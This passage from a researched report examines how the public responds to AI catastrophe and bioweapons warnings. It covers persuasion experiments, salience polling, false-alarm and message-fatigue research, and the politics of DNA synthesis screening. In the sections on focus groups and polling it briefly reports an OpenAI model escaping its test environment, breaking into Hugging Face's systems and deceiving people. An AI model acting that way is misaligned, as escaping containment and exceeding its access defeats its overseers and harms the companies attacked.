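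Hou and colleagues found that people thought AI's effect on society was less positive after reading the packet. The data fit a change in views about 147,000 times better than no change. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, shows how strong the evidence for a change is, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

People also became less confident that safety testing works, with a Bayes factor of about 37. This could be awkward for the companies, which usually present testing as part of the remedy. In Witte's terms, a frightening text may raise perceived threat while lowering response efficacy, the belief that the remedy works. But participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, so the questions may account for some of the change. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times.

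Other views hardly changed. There was moderate evidence that the packet did not affect how much people blamed users or developers for harm, or their expectations about AI replacing human workers. The results were inconclusive on whether it changed views about people losing control of AI, which is surprising for a packet about catastrophic risks. The packet seems to have made people gloomier about AI in general without changing all their opinions about it.

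Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer message. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked more questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

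Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if nobody outside the companies interfered. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

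Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This makes sense because newcomers were hearing many of the arguments for the first time, but the groups are very small.

The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate at the start was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given in a similar survey in 2023. The survey had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who ran it. Some attendees may have given higher answers because they knew what the event was meant to show.

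Experts may be harder to persuade in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academics. Each read one of four texts. Three were warnings, including an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that was mainly about other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Only about 20 people per text remained by the end of the survey, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

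Some advocates report much larger effects. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson, who ran the pilot, took this as evidence that brief explanations work. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, and many will say that it did out of politeness. Kestin and Soares instead asked the same question before and after, and found smaller effects.

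### Borrowed warnings and real incidents

Many AI warnings rely on the argument that everyone should be worried because the people who build these systems are. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that this argument works on only part of the public. Engagious, an American message-testing firm, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions.

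In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the second round, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, broken into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and deceived people. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the account had "a sizable persuasive effect", and dangers that had seemed speculative in the first round now seemed real.

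This is useful evidence about how people reason, but it is weak support for any estimate of the effect's size. Engagious did not report the number of participants or their scores. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, any of which could have helped, such as acknowledging that AI risks could sound like science fiction and replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

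The incident at Hugging Face was also a case of misalignment, and people who warn about biological weapons have no comparable incident to cite. The closest is Anthropic's report of five biology cases, in which nobody was hurt and the company did not claim that anyone meant harm. A convincing example of someone using a chatbot to make a biological weapon would be the disaster that the warnings are meant to prevent. Warnings about biological weapons will therefore probably keep relying on test results and expert opinion, and some audiences will keep finding them hypothetical.

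However, fear may matter less for policy than the companies assume. In the first round, participants supported six specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept particular rules than "more regulation" in general.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

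Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety), the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations (a European think tank). They believe that catastrophic risks are real but that most people will not campaign about them.

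Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people pay little attention to warnings of extinction from AI: they avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but parents can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

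The argument about death, which comes from terror management theory, is the weakest of the three. The theory says that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions on fear appeals, 89 of which mentioned death, and found no support for any of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these psychological effects in the case of AI.

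Their message test is better evidence. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with what the researchers called "modest engagement", ahead of those about inequality and mental health. Messages about existential risk came last.

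Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues thought worries about global security had probably raised the messages' scores. The test took place just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile attack.

This kind of test makes people choose between messages, so it shows which ones they prefer but not whether any of them works. Even if all 18 messages were weak, one would still come first. People were also predicting what would make them act, and nobody checked whether they later acted.

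Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. Legislators worried about chatbots and suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. A regulator could later use the same powers to examine biological risks. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They admit that this might not happen and that legislators might stop at parental controls.

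The overlap is only partial for biological weapons. An auditor who checks how a chatbot treats lonely teenagers needs different skills and confidential information from one who checks its knowledge of virology, and a campaign about children would not lead to DNA screening. People might also feel misled, and lose trust, if they learned that a group campaigning about jobs was mainly worried about extinction.

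### How little is known about weapons messages

The table shows what danger each study described and how the researchers looked for an effect.

| Study | Danger in the message | Participants | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophic risks from AI | 10,800 across all groups | People who read other headlines or none |
| Hou and colleagues | Several severe, large-scale dangers | 97 | Their own earlier answers |
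| Kestin and Soares | Extinction caused by superintelligence | 89 | Their own earlier answers |
| Field | Mostly advanced AI beyond human control | 111 across all groups | People who read an ordinary news article |
| Engagious | Several, including people causing a catastrophe with AI | Not stated | Groups that heard a different script |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes, including weapons of mass destruction | 1,063 | Other messages |

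Only Trippenbach and colleagues tested weapons as a separate theme, and they used three one-line messages. None of the studies compared people given a real company warning about biological weapons, such as OpenAI's post of June 2025, with people who had not read it. None followed participants for weeks to see whether the worry lasted, or tested whether a tenth warning has the same effect as the first.

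Findings about extinction warnings may not apply to warnings about weapons. A biological attack is easier to imagine than a takeover by superintelligent AI, because epidemics and terrorist attacks have happened before, and in the message test, messages about weapons did better than messages about existential risk. Weapons warnings also involve human attackers, which could make people angrier with the attackers and less critical of AI companies, or angrier with the companies for supplying the attackers. No published experiment seems to have tested either possibility.

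### Believing it without making it a priority

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about. It can be low even when people think the danger is enormous. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

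A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The figures also imply that most of the voters who did put AI in their top two did not expect extinction. They may have been thinking about jobs, children or data centres.

The headline's "don't care" is too strong. A voter who is struggling to pay rent can care about AI and still name the cost of living and health care instead. Some people may have said "likely" to express general unease without expecting everyone to die. Another explanation, from Witte's model, is that people who see no way to prevent a disaster stop thinking about it. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations, which matters because showing people what they can do would help only if they feel powerless.

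Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they hadn't shown how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it in 2022.

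Safety groups are trying to make AI a higher priority for voters without waiting for a crisis. For about a decade, their wealthy donors had mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the groups were turning to video creators to reach the public. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, described "a massive awareness gap". However, the poll suggests that lack of awareness is only part of the problem, since millions of voters already say they expect the worst and still vote on other issues. AI may rank higher now, because the poll took place three months before the alarm of September 2026.

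## Do people stop listening when warnings are repeated?

False alarms can make people respond less to later warnings, but the effect is usually smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Studies of tornado warnings have had conflicting results on whether it happens at all, and nobody seems to have tested it with warnings about AI and weapons. In polls, Americans' views of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026, so the public has not obviously grown used to the danger.

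Repetition can affect people in three ways that are easy to confuse. The false-alarm effect is a weaker response to warnings after the event predicted by earlier ones did not happen. Message fatigue is weariness with a message heard too often, whether or not it was accurate. The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to believe a statement more because they have heard it before. Someone who sees a tenth article about chatbots and biological weapons may doubt it because no attack followed the first nine, skip it out of boredom, or find it more plausible because it sounds familiar.

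### Shocks and storms that never came

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the classic laboratory experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock and gave them three warnings as it approached. When he cancelled the shock and later threatened another, they showed less fear the second time. He thought this was because the cancelled threat had made the warning less credible. In some versions, volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted right after the first warning.

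US tornado warnings provide a larger test, as about three quarters of them are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, even after allowing for differences such as the storms' strength. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly bad one, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

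This is the most worrying evidence for anyone who issues warnings, but it is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, gathered more direct evidence by interviewing people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. However, a county's actual rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they had not noticed, so the counties may have differed in some other way.

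Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the number of tornado warnings nor the actual share that were false alarms predicted whether people had taken protective action. On average, people guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who often take shelter remember more occasions when no tornado came.

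The gap between 39% and 87% may partly reflect different definitions of a false alarm. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, but a family that saw one pass a few miles away would probably not call it that. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argued that the official statistics misrepresent the true number of false alarms, and they questioned the common belief that false alarms make the public less willing to respond.

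Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react to a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. They were predicting and recalling their own reactions, and probably described them too favorably, but their answers don't suggest that people feel cheated when a storm misses them.

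The field evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes do harm but do not reliably make people stop listening. Trainor and colleagues list earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no effect. Most people who evacuate unnecessarily before a hurricane say they would evacuate again, according to research that LeClerc (2014) reviews in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

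### The cost of fewer false alarms

An organisation can reduce false alarms by warning only when it is more certain, but it will then miss more real events. LeClerc and Joslyn measured both sides of this trade-off in an experiment with 354 students (*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, 2015).

Each student played the manager of a company that salts roads in winter. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the road unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how cautious the advice was. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

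| The computer advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The last column compares students' choices with those of students who received no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and 1.16 means students made the advised choice 16% more often than they would have without it.

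Students trusted the most cautious computer least and took little notice of it, which is a false-alarm effect. But the computer with the fewest false alarms had no influence, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that each kind of error in real tornado warnings reduced trust in the National Weather Service.

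Telling students the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. Giving the probability at the 20% setting raised the influence of the advice from 1.11 to 1.20. Reducing false alarms by moving to the 30% setting, without giving probabilities, made no significant difference. In a summary for *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015), LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings.

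Showing people probabilities sometimes made them less cautious. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. The probability was accurate, but it seemed too small to act on. People might likewise fail to act if an AI developer put the yearly chance of an attack at 1%, even if the possible deaths justified expensive precautions.

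According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, weather forecasters now wait for stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more storms. Simmons told the newspaper that this had merit. However, he and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives just by accepting shorter warning times in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

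AI developers are at the cautious end of this scale because they treat a model as dangerous when they cannot rule out that it is. The salting experiment suggests that they will lose some trust as a result. It cannot show how much, because even the most cautious computer in the experiment was right about a third of the time, whereas the public has not yet seen an AI weapons warning come true.

### When is a weapons warning a false alarm?

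A tornado warning covers one place for perhaps an hour, so people soon know whether it was right. Most warnings about AI and weapons of mass destruction have no deadline, so strictly speaking they cannot become false alarms.

Listeners may still count warnings about AI and weapons of mass destruction as false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, the answers varied widely, and some people included any warning of a storm that had not threatened their own property. By that standard, every AI weapons warning so far has been a false alarm for nearly everyone who heard it.

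Warnings about AI and weapons also lack an all-clear. After a storm passes, people can feel relieved and grateful, which may protect the forecaster's reputation. AI developers rarely announce that a model they treated as dangerous turned out to be harmless. They may not know, and the same warning applies to the stronger model that usually replaces it. Publishing such a finding might gain a developer some credibility. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), from the UCL Warning Research Centre, advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust.

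### Tired of hearing it

People can tire of a warning even if it has always been right. Most smokers believe that smoking causes cancer, but many are sick of hearing about it. In *Message Fatigue* (2017), Jiyeon So, Soela Kim and Heather Cohen defined fatigue as exhaustion and boredom after long exposure to similar messages. They developed a 17-item questionnaire to measure four parts of it: the feeling of having heard a message too often, the feeling that it contains nothing new, exhaustion and tedium.

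In a later study of messages about obesity, Kim and So examined two ways fatigue could weaken a warning. Tired people may stop paying attention, or they may resent the pressure and argue back. A bored reader may scroll past an article about biological weapons without rejecting its claims, while an irritated reader may start looking for reasons to reject them.

This research shows that people who say they are tired of a message also tend to say they avoid or resist it. The research is much weaker evidence that repetition caused the resistance, because someone who disliked the advice from the start would probably also complain of hearing it too often. A better test would randomly assign people to hear a warning once, five times or twenty times over several months.

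The tornado surveys offer a little evidence from real warnings. The number of warnings a county had received did not predict whether its residents protected themselves. But each warning was about an immediate danger, and counties received only about 13 on average in five years. A person who follows AI news could easily see that many articles about weapons risks in a month.

People with warning fatigue complain that warnings are too frequent and too alike, so better forecasting would do little to reduce it. A developer could help by publicizing a system card only when its findings have changed. The developer would still have to publish every card, but people would hear fewer announcements that contained nothing new.

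### Familiar statements seem truer

Repetition can also make a claim more convincing. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students in three sessions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. Some statements appeared in every session, and students' ratings of these rose from session to session. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

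Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies of this effect in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010). People rated statements 0.39 standard deviations truer after repetition than before, and rated repeated statements 0.49 standard deviations truer than new ones. Both figures are larger than the average effect of 0.29 for frightening messages, although rating the truth of trivia is very different from changing one's mind about a serious danger.

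Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people some trivia statements as many as 27 times. Belief in the statements kept rising with repetition, but the second exposure increased it the most. If warnings about AI work the same way, the first few articles about biological weapons should do much more than the fortieth to make the idea seem plausible.

Repetition can be less effective when the source has an obvious purpose. Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback (2013) varied how often a statement appeared within a single text. Repetition made the statement more credible, but when it was frequent, readers also noticed the attempt to persuade them and trusted the source less. Repeated warnings from AI companies could easily have this effect, since many people already suspect the companies of marketing.

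The illusory truth effect is a reason to be cautious about the public's agreement with these warnings. A tenth warning based on the same tests may make the danger feel more certain even though it adds almost no evidence. People who often hear critics call the warnings "just marketing" may also come to believe that for equally poor reasons.

### Nine years of colour-coded alerts

The US terror alert system is a national example of repeated warnings, though there was no control group. The government introduced it in March 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with five colours ranging from green for low risk to red for severe risk. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and officials raised it to orange several times.

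One of these alerts, in February 2003, was partly about weapons of mass destruction. Officials raised the level to orange, citing concerns that included chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and the government suggested that households keep plastic sheeting and duct tape to seal a room. Some shops sold out. No attack followed, and people across the country joked about the duct tape.

People had several reasons to lose interest in the alerts. Officials seldom explained what had changed, and people could do little differently on an orange day. The level for air travel stayed at orange from 2006 until the system ended, so airport loudspeakers repeated the same warning for more than four years. This is closer to message fatigue than to a false-alarm effect, because a constant alert level doesn't predict a specific event that could fail to happen.

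Some people also suspected a political motive. The sociologist Robb Willer (2004) found that President George W. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of almost three points after a terror warning. The president could therefore benefit from an alert, but the finding doesn't show that officials issued any alert for that reason. Critics of AI companies similarly infer a financial motive when a warning comes shortly before a share sale.

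In 2009 a government task force concluded that the public had lost confidence in the colour-coded alert system. Its replacement, introduced in April 2011, dropped the colours and used alerts that described a particular threat and expired on a set date. This history supports the view that people stop listening to vague and permanent warnings. It cannot show how much repetition contributed, because memories of the 2001 attacks were also fading and the Iraq war had damaged trust in official claims about weapons.

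### A forecast with a deadline

In December 2008, a bipartisan US commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission said that unless governments acted decisively and urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

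No such attack happened by the deadline, at least in the ordinary sense of "weapon of mass destruction". In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Barack Obama and a senator, but nobody died. That month US prosecutors charged a man with using a weapon of mass destruction in the Boston Marathon bombing, because the legal definition covers ordinary bombs. Islamic State used a chemical weapon in Syria in 2015, but that was after the deadline, and the commission had concentrated on biological and nuclear weapons.

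In January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. That grade makes it hard for the commission's defenders to point to the word "unless" in its forecast and argue that governments had prevented an attack.

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, had already criticised this kind of claim in a 2005 study for the US Army War College. He argued that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat of bioterrorism. He thought officials were spending billions of dollars based on imagined vulnerabilities, with little analysis of what terrorists had tried or could do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money, scientists and years to work, but its biological attacks failed.

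The absence of the predicted attack by 2013 favours Leitenberg's view over the commission's. It does not settle the argument about AI, because his case depended heavily on terrorists' lack of skill, and AI developers warn that their models could supply some of the missing skill. A critic who cites the failed forecast against today's warnings still has to show that the necessary skills are as hard to acquire now as they were for Aum Shinrikyo.

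### What does silence prove?

A lack of attacks is evidence that the risk is low, but often very weak evidence. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a biological attack at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. That difference could determine whether the risk is a national priority or a minor concern. Yet ten years without an attack would be likely under either estimate, with a chance of about 90% (0.99^10) if the first expert is right and about 99% if the second is.

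| Years without an attack | Chance if the yearly risk is 1% | Chance if the yearly risk is 0.1% | Evidence in favour of the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |

The last column divides the chance of silence under the lower estimate by the chance under the higher one. Someone who at first thought the two experts equally likely to be right should think, after ten quiet years, that the second has only a 52% chance of being right. It would take about 77 quiet years to make the second expert twice as likely to be right as the first.

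Even this assumes that the risk stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. Years in which people had only weak models provide little evidence about the danger from strong ones, and safeguards may have prevented some attacks. Capable chatbots have also been public for only about four years.

Forecasts that an event is likely by a given date are much easier to test. For an attack to be more likely than not within five years, the yearly risk must be at least 13%. Suppose a critic of the commission had said in 2008 that the chance of an attack in those five years was only 5%. Five years without an attack had a 95% chance if the critic was right and at most a 50% chance if the commission was right, so the quiet years favoured the critic by at least 1.9 to 1. It would take about 70 quiet years to provide as much evidence for a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1%.

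One failed forecast doesn't prove that the commission was foolish, because forecasters who give events a 51% chance should expect to be wrong almost half the time. A series of failed forecasts would be stronger evidence, but few weapons warnings are precise enough to be judged right or wrong.

People probably infer too much from years without an attack. LeClerc describes research which found that people tend to think rare events less likely when they experience a series of chances than when they read a description of the odds. Most of the time they see nothing happen. Someone who has heard warnings for ten years without an attack may therefore feel that the warnings were wrong, even though those ten years are almost as compatible with a 1% risk as with a 0.1% risk.

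### Has the public become less worried about AI?

Polls taken over several years could show whether the public has stopped listening, but their results show no consistent trend. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. The share fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026.

Other pollsters ask different questions. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found a sharp rise in the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) repeated questions from 2024 about confidence in the government and companies. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, just after the week of warnings from AI researchers and executives.

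| Pollster | View of AI | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | It does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | It will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Pew | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate it | 62% (2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
| Pew | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
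| Reuters/Ipsos | It is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The levels are not comparable between pollsters. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. Quinnipiac reported no such answer, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side or give no opinion.

Gallup's figures are consistent with several explanations. Concern fell between 2023 and 2025, which could mean that people were tiring of the warnings or had noticed that no disaster followed. It then rose in 2026, which could mean that the warnings were working. The same people could have become bored in 2024 and frightened again in 2026, but the figures would look the same if they had never paid attention to warnings about weapons.

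Worry about jobs explains the recent rise at least as well. Among adults under 30, the share who said AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest increase of any age group. The share in that group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Weapons warnings are a less likely cause, because in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues they appealed mainly to the oldest participants.

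The Reuters/Ipsos poll does not establish whether warnings changed people's views of AI, even though about 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that large AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. The share who saw AI's impact as negative was only three points higher than a month earlier. Each poll had a margin of error of about three points, so the margin for the difference between them was about four, and opinion may not have changed. Even if the rise was real, the warnings may not have caused it, because Americans were also hearing about an OpenAI agent that had broken into another company and about the effects of data centres on local communities.

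Pew's results show how politics can change people's confidence in AI regulation without any change in AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans and people who lean Republican with low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, it rose from 54% to 74%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during that period, which is a more likely explanation than any warning from an AI company.

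An unchanged total can also hide opposite movements. The share of people with low confidence in companies stayed at 59%, but it fell by seven points among Republicans and rose by six among Democrats. The total could hide fatigue in the same way if people who follow AI closely have tired of the warnings while others are hearing them for the first time. Pollsters could look for this by asking the same people every few months how many warnings they had heard and how likely they thought an attack was.

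## Do the warnings lead to laws and protective measures?

Warnings about AI and weapons have led to action mainly where biosecurity experts already had a measure ready. The best example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The US government is phasing in a rule requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, but Congress has not extended it to everyone else. Broader requests, such as slower AI development or compulsory safety tests for AI models, have made almost no progress in Washington.

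### The June 2026 letter

A laboratory can order custom-made DNA online and receive it within days. Nearly all customers want it for ordinary research, but someone could try to buy genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with a list of worrying sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The supplier can then refuse the sale, but screening is voluntary, according to a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

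In early June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening compulsory for synthetic DNA and RNA and the machines that make them. The signatories also want suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the letter in full.

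The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. NSCEB (2026), a federal commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories in the week of publication, and about 60 more people have added their names. The signatories include the Nobel laureate David Baker, the biosecurity researchers Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, several former defence officials, and the leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA. Sayash Kapoor, a well-known critic of AI hype who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

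Kapoor could do so consistently because the letter requires very little agreement about AI. The signatories called the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed". They saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors, but added that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Fortune was much less careful in its headline, which described the chief executives as warning that AI was making it "too easy to design and create bioweapons" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

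The letter contains no demands on AI companies. DNA suppliers would do the screening and pay for it, so Altman and Amodei gave up almost nothing by signing, and their signatures are weak evidence of how seriously they take the danger. The large suppliers have a commercial reason to want the rule, because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that leading companies have long asked for rules that would put competitors on equal terms. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the risks of such a law. But honest suppliers and the public have similar interests here, since both want careless suppliers to start screening.

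### What Congress did with it

The signatories applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway" without naming a bill. Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at the foundation, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he hoped Congress would now pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced four months earlier. The bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department write rules requiring suppliers to screen orders and customers. Suppliers would also undergo audits, and a company that broke the rules could pay up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

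The letter came late in a long process.

| Date | Step | Who has to screen, or buy from suppliers that do |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists make poliovirus by chemical synthesis | Nobody |
| 2009 | Suppliers form a consortium to develop safeguards | Nobody; members volunteer |
| April 2024 | The Biden administration issues a screening framework | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to revise or replace the framework | The same, pending a new policy |
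| January 2026 | Cotton and Klobuchar introduce S. 3741 | All suppliers, if it passes |
| June 2026 | AI leaders and scientists publish the open letter | No change |
| July 2026 | The House passes H.R. 3029, on standards | Nobody |
| August 2026 | House members introduce a second screening bill, H.R. 10197 | No change unless it passes |
| November 2026 | The White House issues a new national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, with checks and penalties |

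Some officials did respond to the letter. Three weeks after it appeared, Senator Jon Ossoff quoted it when he wrote to the White House science office about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Ossoff, 2026). Evidence of a warning's influence is rarely much more direct than this. Google DeepMind also endorsed S. 3741 that summer.

The House acted on 20 July, but on a weaker bill that also predated the letter. According to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), H.R. 3029 directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, to research better screening methods and to convene suppliers, universities and others to agree on good practice. It sets aside $5 million a year for this until 2031, from money Congress had already authorised for NIST. It doesn't make screening mandatory. Brian Babin, the Republican who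 chairs the House science committee, told members that it "does not create a new regulatory regime", and the committee's summary describes it as biosecurity "without regulation".

Wentzel called compulsory screening "noncontroversial", and nobody in the House debate spoke against screening itself. The difficulty seems to be making it compulsory, since members of both parties readily passed a bill that offers suppliers help, while bills that would impose requirements on them stayed in committee. A House subcommittee held a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity on 16 September, less than a week after Anthropic published its five biology cases.

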